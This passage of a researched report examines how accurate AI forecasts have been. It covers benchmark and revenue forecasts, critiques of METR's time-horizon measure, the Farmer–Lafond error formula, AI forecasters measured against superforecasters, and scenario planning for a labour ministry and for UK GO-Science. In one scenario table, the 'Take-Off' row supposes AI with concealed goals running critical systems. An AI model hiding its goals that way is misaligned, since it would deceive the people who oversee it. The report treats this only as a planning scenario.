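| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
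| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2021 and 2022. But they looked only a year ahead, and the participants already believed AI was moving fast, so it is hard to say how much forecasters in general had improved.

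The FrontierMath result also involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. These errors offset each other, so the forecasts taken together were almost exactly right.

Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during the year. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, though three questions are too few to judge anyone by. On the weapons question, many participants argued that a model could hardly invent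 a new kind of threat, but they underestimated the other part of OpenAI's definition, which covered meaningful help to people with basic training.

The revenue forecast was wrong partly because the organisers' starting figure was too low. Their $4.7 billion total used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold. That growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated number explains about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

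Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey and still predicted only $17 billion in revenue. She reviewed her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. She notes that people are usually thought to make the opposite mistake, underestimating progress on benchmarks and overestimating how useful AI will be, and she felt she had done so herself in earlier years.

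People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that a naive reading of the accurate benchmark forecasts would put the world on track for such machines in 2030. One year of scores is weak support for that date, since the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate.

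### Forecasts without probabilities

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has the longest public record of AI forecasts. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which Benaich's team grades in the following edition. By 2026 the team had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate was 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The ten predictions graded in 2026 did worse than usual, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

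Nobody can tell whether 48% is a good score, because the team gave no probabilities with its predictions. Being right half the time is remarkable for unlikely events but poor for safe bets, and the list contains both. In 2024 the team predicted that no challenger would seriously weaken Nvidia's market position, which amounted to predicting no change. In 2025 it predicted that a video game generated in real time would become the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch, but none came close.

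Benaich's team also grades its own predictions. It publishes a reason for each grade so that readers can check it, and some of the grades in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) look generous. One prediction was that a small image-recognition model would match the best one with a tenth of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team graded this a hit based on a model that had about a fifth as many and scored slightly lower. It also graded as a hit the prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the US Billboard chart or Spotify's Top Hits, but the stated evidence includes a song that reached number 27 in Germany. Downgrading both to partial hits would reduce the share of full hits only to 45%.

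In many of its misses, the team was right about what would happen but expected it too soon. In 2018 it predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That didn't happen, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The prediction was rightly counted as a miss. It might still have helped a company decide in 2018 whether to stockpile chips, but it would have misled the company about when to do so.

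### How benchmark forecasts go wrong

The most common mistake has been to see a fast trend and forecast slower progress. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some participants did not extend the existing trend, writing that the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The second argument concerned a factor that a trend line leaves out, but it also proved wrong.

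Even forecasters who know about this mistake repeat it. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours the next month. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, another forecaster describes underestimating two successive rounds of models.

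Cotra's first forecast may have been too low and her second too high. Naam cites an autumn estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, presumably with a 50% success rate. Todd inferred this from a capability index. METR's tests may never show whether he is right, because its measurements above 16 hours were already unreliable in May.

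Forecasters can also extend a trend past the point where it has to stop. Some participants in the AI Digest survey forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest score the tasks allow. The organisers had supplied the limits for each task, but those participants don't seem to have used them. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88%, but all the models Epoch AI had tested by the end of 2025 had together solved only 87% of the problems. Between 5% and 10% of the problems are probably faulty, so no model is likely to reach 100%.

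Extrapolating the odds of success, instead of the percentage, keeps forecast scores below 100%. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 20% to 50% in a year. A straight line puts it at 80% after another year and at an impossible 110% after two. The odds rose from 0.25 to 1, a factor of four. If they keep growing at that rate, they reach 4 and then 16, which correspond to scores of 80% and 94%. If a tenth of the questions are faulty, the forecaster should fit the curve to the other nine-tenths and expect the score to level off at about 90%.

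The measure can also change while a forecast is waiting to be scored. In July 2025 the maintainers of the OSWorld benchmark changed most of its tasks, and a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages, which can also change. Epoch AI first gave the year's best score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from 6 points to 13. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April 2025, so the organisers had to cancel the forecasting question about it. Cancelling is reasonable, but it can bias a forecasting record if companies tend to withdraw a measure when its result would be awkward.

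METR's revisions show how much a change of test can matter. METR reports that when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. It also reports that correcting a statistical mistake in March cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to another 20%. A 2025 forecast of a time horizon with a 30% margin of error could have been judged right or wrong depending on which version of METR's estimates was used.

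### Witkin's case against METR's measure

These revisions leave open the larger question of whether the time horizon measures anything that forecasters should extrapolate. Witkin thinks it doesn't. He objects that the tasks are artificial and argues that METR's scale of human working times is unsound.

METR's original chart used 286 successful human attempts, about three per task. METR recruited the people mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on a task received the bonus for speed, so most people could expect to earn more by working slowly. The recruits also lacked the background knowledge an employee would have. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the recruits. Witkin argues that if a "five-hour" task would take a specialist one hour, calling it a five-hour task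 exaggerates how much specialist labour the AI can replace.

He also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR drew from its main collection. Eleven had published solutions, and another ten had published questions.

METR accepts much of this criticism. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the measure's main designers wrote that the best engineers would be faster than METR's contractors, and that different but reasonable ways of averaging human times would move the results by more than 25%. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, and he wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Using slower contractors makes tasks look longer, but some of METR's other choices make them look shorter, such as leaving out the hours of people who gave up.

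The designer still defends the growth rate, which would stay the same if every human completion time were too long by the same factor. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven, because a specialist may save little time on a one-minute task and much more on a ten-hour one. If so, METR's scale overstates the length of long tasks more than short ones, and real progress is slower than the chart shows.

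METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose the task times are right for the shortest tasks and 18 times too long for the longest, which is the most extreme figure from METR's comparison, with the error growing steadily in between. The true span is then a factor of about 560, or 9.1 doublings, and the doubling time rises from seven months to about ten. That is a large correction for anyone forecasting a date, but the trend would still be exponential.

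Witkin's criticism applies more strongly to claims that progress has recently sped up. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, and METR's set then contained only 14 tasks of that length. With so few tasks, chance alone can move a 50% success rate by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The enlarged set has more long tasks, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The METR designer concedes that if those estimates are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

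In an exchange with readers published by Transformer, Witkin said that people should conclude nothing from the graph except that AI is getting better at software engineering. One reader objected that METR had found similar trends in other fields. Witkin answered that the other tests share the same faults, and that AI companies train their models to do well on them all. The reader also asked him to write down what he expected a better-designed study to find, and he said he would consider it.

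METR's trend seems to deserve more than zero weight. METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, and over the next nine months or so time horizons grew about sixfold, when the trend implied growth of about 2.4 times. The forecast was too slow, but someone who had used it would have been much closer than someone who expected little change. But this tests the trend only on METR's own tasks, and Witkin's strongest point is about everything outside them.

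### From benchmarks to real work

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score perfectly and still learn little about what AI will do for an employer. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can grade, and AI companies can train models on the same kind of task because the automatic score lets a model practise. Models therefore tend to be best at the work that benchmarks contain. METR's designer thinks this is hard to avoid, since a tester would have to invent more realistic exercises than the companies do.

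Several of METR's results show the effect. In its original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which most resembles ordinary work. A later METR study found that performance dropped substantially when people judged an AI's work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests in its November 2026 update useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

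The type of work matters as much as how messy it is. Time horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceived images poorly. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it, so a forecaster who assumes that AI takes over cheap jobs before expensive ones would be wrong there.

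Benchmarks can also understate what AI can do. Cotra notes that agents have written web browsers and compilers (programs that translate code for a computer to run), projects that would take a person weeks or months. She thinks the time horizon for such precisely specified work was already above 100 hours when METR's estimate for the best model was 12. How well a benchmark result carries over to other work seems to depend largely on how easily people can specify and check that work.

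How much time an AI saves depends on how long it takes to instruct it and check its work, as well as on its time horizon. Suppose an AI has an eight-hour time horizon, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, and the person does the task herself whenever it fails. If writing the instructions and checking the result take one hour, she spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours per task and saves three. If they take four hours, she spends an average of eight and saves nothing.

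### Are capabilities easier to forecast than impacts?

Epoch AI concluded from the 2025 survey that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on AI's effects in the world. The ranges in the survey table support this. On average, about 81% of forecasters' 80% ranges contained the actual result for the five benchmarks, compared with 58% for revenue and 73% for public concern, so forecasters were overconfident on the two real-world questions.

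But two questions are very few, and having more than a hundred people answer each one does not provide a hundred separate tests. If revenue had grown threefold that year instead of nearly fivefold, forecasters would have looked very good at predicting it. Neither question clearly measures impact. Revenue mainly measures deployment, because it shows how much customers pay for AI but little about what they achieve with it. Public concern is an effect of AI, but a poll answer about "technology" can also reflect worries about social media. OpenAI's risk ratings, which Epoch AI grouped with real-world effects, are judgements about what models can do.

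The comparison also depends on the scale. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can look, while revenue has no such limit. On Cybench, the median forecast implied that models would fail 38% of the tasks, but they failed 18%. The forecast failure rate was therefore off by a factor of 2.1, slightly more than the factor of 1.9 for revenue.

Other records don't settle the question. An analysis of the *State of AI Report*'s predictions up to 2024 counted partial hits as half. Predictions about products, adoption and companies' behaviour scored 75%, and those about research scored 63%. This is the reverse of the expected pattern, but with 10 predictions in the first group and 16 in the second, the difference could easily be chance. Predictions about investment and about geopolitics each scored only 38%, with four predictions in each group. The worst misses of 2021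 and 2022 were about capabilities.

AI's impacts are still probably harder to forecast than its capabilities, because forecasters of capabilities have recent trends to extend, while data on jobs, productivity or crime arrive late and reflect many things besides AI. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on AI's effects, which would help forecasters and anyone who later grades them. The 2022 tournament will provide a better test in 2030, when answers are due to its questions about labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services.

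## How far ahead can a forecast be trusted?

Most scored AI forecasts reached no more than about three years ahead, but people who plan power stations or pensions need to look ten or twenty years ahead. Evidence from other fields suggests that trends in technology costs can guide planners for a decade or more, and that experts can forecast a few slow-moving matters decades ahead. AI has a short record and changes quickly, so forecasts about it probably become unreliable much sooner.

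### Why errors grow with distance

Suppose a forecaster extends the price trend of a technology. Every year brings surprises, such as a better factory process or a shortage of materials, and they accumulate because each year's price starts from where the last year's surprises left it. She has also estimated the trend's slope from limited data, and if it is off by two percentage points a year, her forecast will be off by about two points after one year and about twenty after ten.

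Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put both errors into one formula. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift), and n(t) is that year's random shock. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and assumes it will continue. If the shocks are independent, her expected squared error τ years ahead, in units of the estimated variance of one year's shock, is

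Ξ(τ) = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The fraction in front accounts for her also having to estimate the typical size of the shocks, and it is the same at every distance. The term τ comes from the accumulated shocks. If these were the only source of error, the typical error would grow with the square root of the distance, and a 20-year forecast would be about 4.5 times as far off as a one-year forecast. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so the slope error causes most of the squared error once the forecast distance exceeds the length of the record.

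| Years ahead | Typical error with 6 years of data (one year ahead = 1) | With 17 years of data | With the slope known exactly | Share of squared error due to the slope, 6 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 50% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 20 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 80% |

(Six years of data give five yearly changes, so m is 5.)

These errors are in logarithms, so a ninefold increase is worse than it sounds. A forecaster who is typically off by 10% after one year will typically be off by a factor of about 2.4 after twenty, and one who is typically off by 50% after one year will be off by a factor of about 40. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, which is a problem for forecasting AI. The fastest improver in their data, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, while METR's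 time horizon grows 3.3-fold a year even at the slower doubling time of seven months.

Testing more AI models would not make the slope much more certain. In a random walk, the estimated slope depends only on the first and last measurements, so extra measurements in between only help check measurement error. The slope becomes more certain only as years pass. METR's record starts with a model from 2019 and is about seven years long, so by this formula, uncertainty about the slope would cause most of the squared error in any forecast for a date after about 2033.

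### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from dates in the past. From each date, they used only the previous six years of data to forecast up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer.

The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and when Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model fitted well at almost every distance. Forecasts also improved with longer records, up to 17 years, the longest record available for enough of the technologies. This is a reason to be careful about extrapolating only AI's recent fast growth, which discards years of evidence about the slope.

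Using 34 years of data on solar panels, Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by roughly 10% a year. They gave only about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. This forecast is useful to a planner seventeen years ahead because it includes the odds as well as a price.

The results make trend extrapolation look more reliable than it is, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude it, and for several decades American experts forecast nuclear costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three. The test shows how well trends continue in technologies that keep improving, and nobody knows yet whether AI will be one of them over the next twenty years.

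The formula also assumes that the drift never changes. Breaks in a trend add to the errors that Farmer and Lafond measured, but the formula can't be used to predict them. If a time horizon of three hours doubled every seven months for twenty years, AI would be completing tasks that take a person millions of years, and no margin of error would make that forecast useful.

### Judgement over months and decades

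People who forecast wars and elections often have no trend to extend, and their skill varies a great deal. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, examines forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence agencies. According to Hindustan Times, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. But the finding covers less than a year, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cautions that it may not hold for other kinds of question.

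The best evidence on longer periods comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last forecasts came due in 2022. Participants had estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Three did: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. In 1997 participants also estimated the chances of forty possible changes to national borders, nine of which happened.

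Specialists in nuclear proliferation did clearly better than other well-educated forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage (0.097 against 0.092). Both sets of specialists still beat a rule that always gave the true frequency of change, even though nobody could have known that frequency in advance. Errors grew with the length of the forecast on both subjects, but 2.5 times as fast on borders.

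So some forecasts 25 years ahead are informative, and expertise can help in one subject and be useless in a neighbouring one. But the study was small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose things that rarely change, so a forecast of no change, such as that Sweden will not build a nuclear bomb, will usually be right. AI capabilities change every few months, so the study gives little reason to trust a 25-year forecast of them.

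It did find that most people underestimate how quickly risk accumulates, an error that also matters for AI. If the chance of an event is 10% in every five-year period, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Participants who started with 10% or more mostly gave lower figures for the later dates than this arithmetic implies. A reader can check someone's 25-year estimate of AI risk against their five-year estimate in the same way.

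One of the nuclear questions was about the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put it at 11% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because nobody used one, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. When a disaster is rare, a single outcome therefore determines which forecasters look more accurate, and forecasts of an AI catastrophe will have the same problem.

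In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for a longer record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that very little could be learned from the old exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be true or false depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Others were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370). But few forecasters gave probabilities, and there were usually no forecasts from a simple rule to compare theirs with. Muehlhauser also checked the common claim that experts do little better than chance when forecasting five years ahead. In Tetlock's earlier work, their accuracy did fall towards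 chance, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like older ones that had already proved wrong. If people in 1970 and people in 2010 both say "about twenty years", the answer depends very little on the state of the technology. The collection may exaggerate this clustering, since people who expect AI in two centuries have less reason to publish a date. More recent forecasts can also draw on years of measurements of systems that do part of the work, which the old ones could not.

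### Do AI forecasters see further?

AI systems have themselves become good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares them with superforecasters on questions about economic data, conflicts and politics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, searches for news, combines forecasts from several language models and has another model review the reasoning. A trend line drawn in 2025 had projected parity for November 2026, about four months after it was announced.

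The comparison is imperfect because the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and a statistical adjustment has to account for the difference between their questions and the newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who last took part two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the adjustment grows less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

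Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters see a recent market price or crowd forecast before answering them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that none of 527 entries, human or AI, demonstrably beat the price they had seen. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own simple AI models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. This matters for distant forecasts because few markets cover events decades away, so an AI would have no good price to start from.

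Metaculus compared AI systems with live human competitors between January and April 2026. On 99 questions, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours building it. The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best forecasters, and Telling the Future (2026), a blog by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

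All of these tests concern events a few months away. Forecasts in the cup extend four months ahead, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) noted in April that the ForecastBench questions that had resolved were mostly those with the shortest horizons. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an edge when forecasting years ahead, but nobody has tested this rigorously.

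Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough idea of how much a better forecaster could gain. Suppose an AI understood a technology so well that it knew the exact slope of the trend. It could forecast 10 years ahead as accurately as someone working from six years of data could forecast 5, and 30 years ahead as accurately as that person could forecast 10. Future shocks would still cause errors, and the AI could reduce those errors only by foreseeing some of the shocks.

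Nobody knows how many such shocks are predictable. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues, which could mean little predictable information remained. It counters that leagues try to keep matches uncertain, and puts about a 70% chance on AI going far beyond the best people. It also suggests that a question such as whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may contain little pure chance, so somebody who understood AI and economics well enough could answer it. That may be true of the direction of change, but the date would still depend on wars, elections and investment booms.

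AI forecasters have a more immediate weakness on conditional questions, the kind policymakers most need answered. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they partly misunderstood what a condition was. The institute's experts thought AI forecasters had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is also using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test whether AI can forecast the effects of a decision. Unlike events in a real country, a saved game can be replayed many times with one thing changed.

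Forecasts of AI progress are also weak. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, but AI solved one in that time. According to the institute's experts, telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress does not fix this, because the forecaster merely raises every AI-related estimate without working out what fast progress would imply.

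### Results that arrive too late

Forecasters improve by finding out where they were wrong, but with a ten-year forecast they have to wait ten years to find out. It takes roughly 85 unrelated outcomes to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time. Someone who made ten 70% forecasts a year, each looking ten years ahead, would need more than 18 years to get enough results. An AI forecaster has even less chance to learn this way, because its developer will have replaced it long before the first result is known.

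One way around the delay is to test AI on the past. A researcher could train a model only on text written before 1990, say, and ask it to forecast the following decades. The model would need to be ignorant of what happened. Metaculus (2026) cites an experiment in which models told to pretend they did not know the outcome still had Brier scores 52% away from those of real ignorance. Search engines also leak later information into tests that are supposed to use only earlier information. A model trained only on old text would avoid both problems, but it would have much less to learn from and might forecast worse for that reason alone.

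Forecasters can also commit to intermediate milestones. Someone who expects AI to do most office work by 2036 could predict what share of customer-service calls it will handle by 2028. A miss would then count against the longer forecast eight years before its deadline. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence, since in the 2022 tournament people's short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their views of long-run risk. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main reasons forecasting of general AI remains immature.

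### Forecasts that change the outcome

A distant forecast also gives people time to react to it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Chipmakers came to treat the prediction as a schedule, and a company that expected its rivals to meet it had to meet it too. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps stating what makers of lasers, chemicals and design software would have to deliver, and when, for the doubling to continue.

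Moore's law is weaker evidence for trend extrapolation than it seems, because it was partly a plan. But Farmer and Lafond found fairly consistent trends in many chemicals and consumer goods that had nothing like the chip industry's roadmaps, so not all steady trends are plans.

Forecasts of AI could speed up its development or slow it down. An investor who reads that general AI is five years away may pay for data centres that help bring it about, and a government that reads the same forecast may pass a law that delays it. Suppose the chance of some AI breakthrough by 2035 is 10% plus 0.8 times whatever probability a respected forecaster publishes, because her forecast attracts investment. The true chance is then 34% if she publishes 30%, 50% if she publishes 50%, and 58% if she publishes 60%. Almost any number she publishes will be nearly right, so a good record would be little evidence that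 she understands AI.

A forecast of disaster can prove false because people act on it. Suppose a government will act only if the published risk is at least 30%, and that acting cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. If the forecaster publishes 30% or more, the government acts and the risk falls to 10%. If she publishes less than 30%, the government does nothing and the risk stays at 40%. No single number she publishes can be correct, so she has to make her forecast conditional, giving a risk of 10% if the government acts and 40% if it doesn't.

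## How are long-range scenarios of AI built and used?

A country that redesigns its pensions or opens medical schools commits itself for decades, far beyond the point where AI forecasts are much use. Planners can still prepare by writing several scenarios and looking for a plan that would work tolerably well in all of them.

### Four futures for a labour ministry

Planners start by fixing the decision and the date, because these determine what the scenarios must cover. A labour ministry, for example, might have to decide in 2027 how to protect office workers who may lose their jobs to AI over the next ten years. Its scenarios can leave out AI weapons, which a defence ministry's would have to include.

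Next they list the forces that could change the outcome, such as AI's abilities, employment law, public trust and the age of the workforce. Some are nearly certain. Everybody who will be over 50 in 2037 is already over 40, so the ministry knows roughly how many older clerks there will be. Pierre Wack of Shell compared such forces to monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which brings a flood downstream within days. Every story includes the near-certain forces, and the stories differ in how the uncertain ones turn out.

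The planners then choose the two uncertain forces that matter most to the decision, and these become the axes. Each should be able to change without the other. Capability and AI companies' revenue would make a poor pair, because it is hard to write a believable story in which one rises sharply and the other collapses. The pace of capability gains and the speed of adoption work better.

| | Employers adopt AI slowly | Employers adopt AI quickly |
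|---|---|---|
| AI improves slowly | Better Tools: clerks use AI much as they use spreadsheets, and few lose their jobs | Cheap Labour: employers replace staff with AI that makes many mistakes, and some later rehire people to correct them |
| AI improves quickly | Behind Glass: AI could do most office work, but liability law and public distrust keep it out | The Rush: AI does most office work, and employers switch within two or three years |

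In a real exercise, each of these scenarios would run to several pages, with dates and causes. Writing them out tests whether each story is plausible, and a planner who can't explain how the world gets from 2027 to The Rush should change that story or drop it.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The ministry can now test three plans in each future. It could wait, build large retraining colleges immediately, or pass a standby law. The law would cost little at first, but it would automatically raise benefits and pay for training if office redundancies exceeded a set level. The table gives invented costs in billions, counting both public spending and the harm to workers.

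| Plan | Better Tools | Cheap Labour | Behind Glass | The Rush | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 7 | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| Build colleges now | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Standby law | 2 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 2 |

A plan's *regret* in a future is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. In The Rush, waiting costs 20 and the best plan, the colleges, costs 12, so waiting has a regret of 8. The standby law is the best plan in only one of the four futures, but its regret never exceeds 2. A ministry that mainly wants to avoid a large mistake would choose it without estimating how likely each future is.

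Officials who do have views about the odds can ask how extreme those views would have to be to change the choice. Let q be the chance of The Rush, and suppose the other three futures share the rest equally. The average costs are then

waiting: 3 + 17q

colleges: 8 + 4q

standby law: 3.3 + 10.7q

The standby law is the cheapest plan if q, the probability of The Rush, is between about 5% and 70%. An official who puts that probability at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 60% should therefore vote for the same plan, even though they disagree strongly about AI.

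Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed this idea at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), and it became known as *robust decision-making*. An analyst runs a plan through a computer model of thousands of futures and searches for the conditions in which it fails. People can then repair the plan, or limit their debate to those conditions. The method can only compare plans that somebody has thought of. If the standby law were not on the list, waiting and building colleges would tie, each with a largest regret of 8.

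### Exploratory sets

Scenarios built on two axes leave out a great deal. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), prepared quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, used five: capability, ownership, safety, use and geopolitics. With two ends to each axis, that makes 32 possible futures, too many to work with. The office's staff checked each outcome against every other and discarded combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

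The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set. It has six axes because reviewers wanted to separate how widely people use AI from how AI affects jobs.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Losses mainly in junior, routine roles | Defences generally keep pace with attacks |
| Open Frontier | The same | Considerable losses | Attacks generally outpace defences |
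| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Some losses and many new jobs | Allies share standards that mostly work |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Widespread losses | Systems are generally safe |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | Unemployment above recession levels | AI with concealed goals runs critical systems |

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have equally capable AI, but Open Frontier is much more dangerous, partly because anyone can download models nearly as good as the best. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have equally capable AI, but differ largely in whether employers keep people involved in the work. Comparing each pair helps an official see how much outcomes depend on things other than capability.

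None of the five scenarios resembles Behind Glass, in which AI is very capable but employers hardly use it. The Government Office for Science generally assumed that better AI leads to wider use, and it lists this assumption among the set's limitations. Any small set has gaps, since six axes scored from 1 to 5 allow 15,625 combinations. But a labour ministry would need to fill this gap, because when AI is very capable but little used, large job losses could follow with little warning from employment figures.

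The office gives no likelihoods for its scenarios and leaves out possible UK government actions, so that officials can test policies against them. Officials can *stress-test* a policy by asking where it would fail in each scenario and which remedies keep recurring. They can use *backcasting*, describing a future they want and working backwards to the steps that lead there. They can also add a shock, such as safety checks on AI systems turning out not to work.

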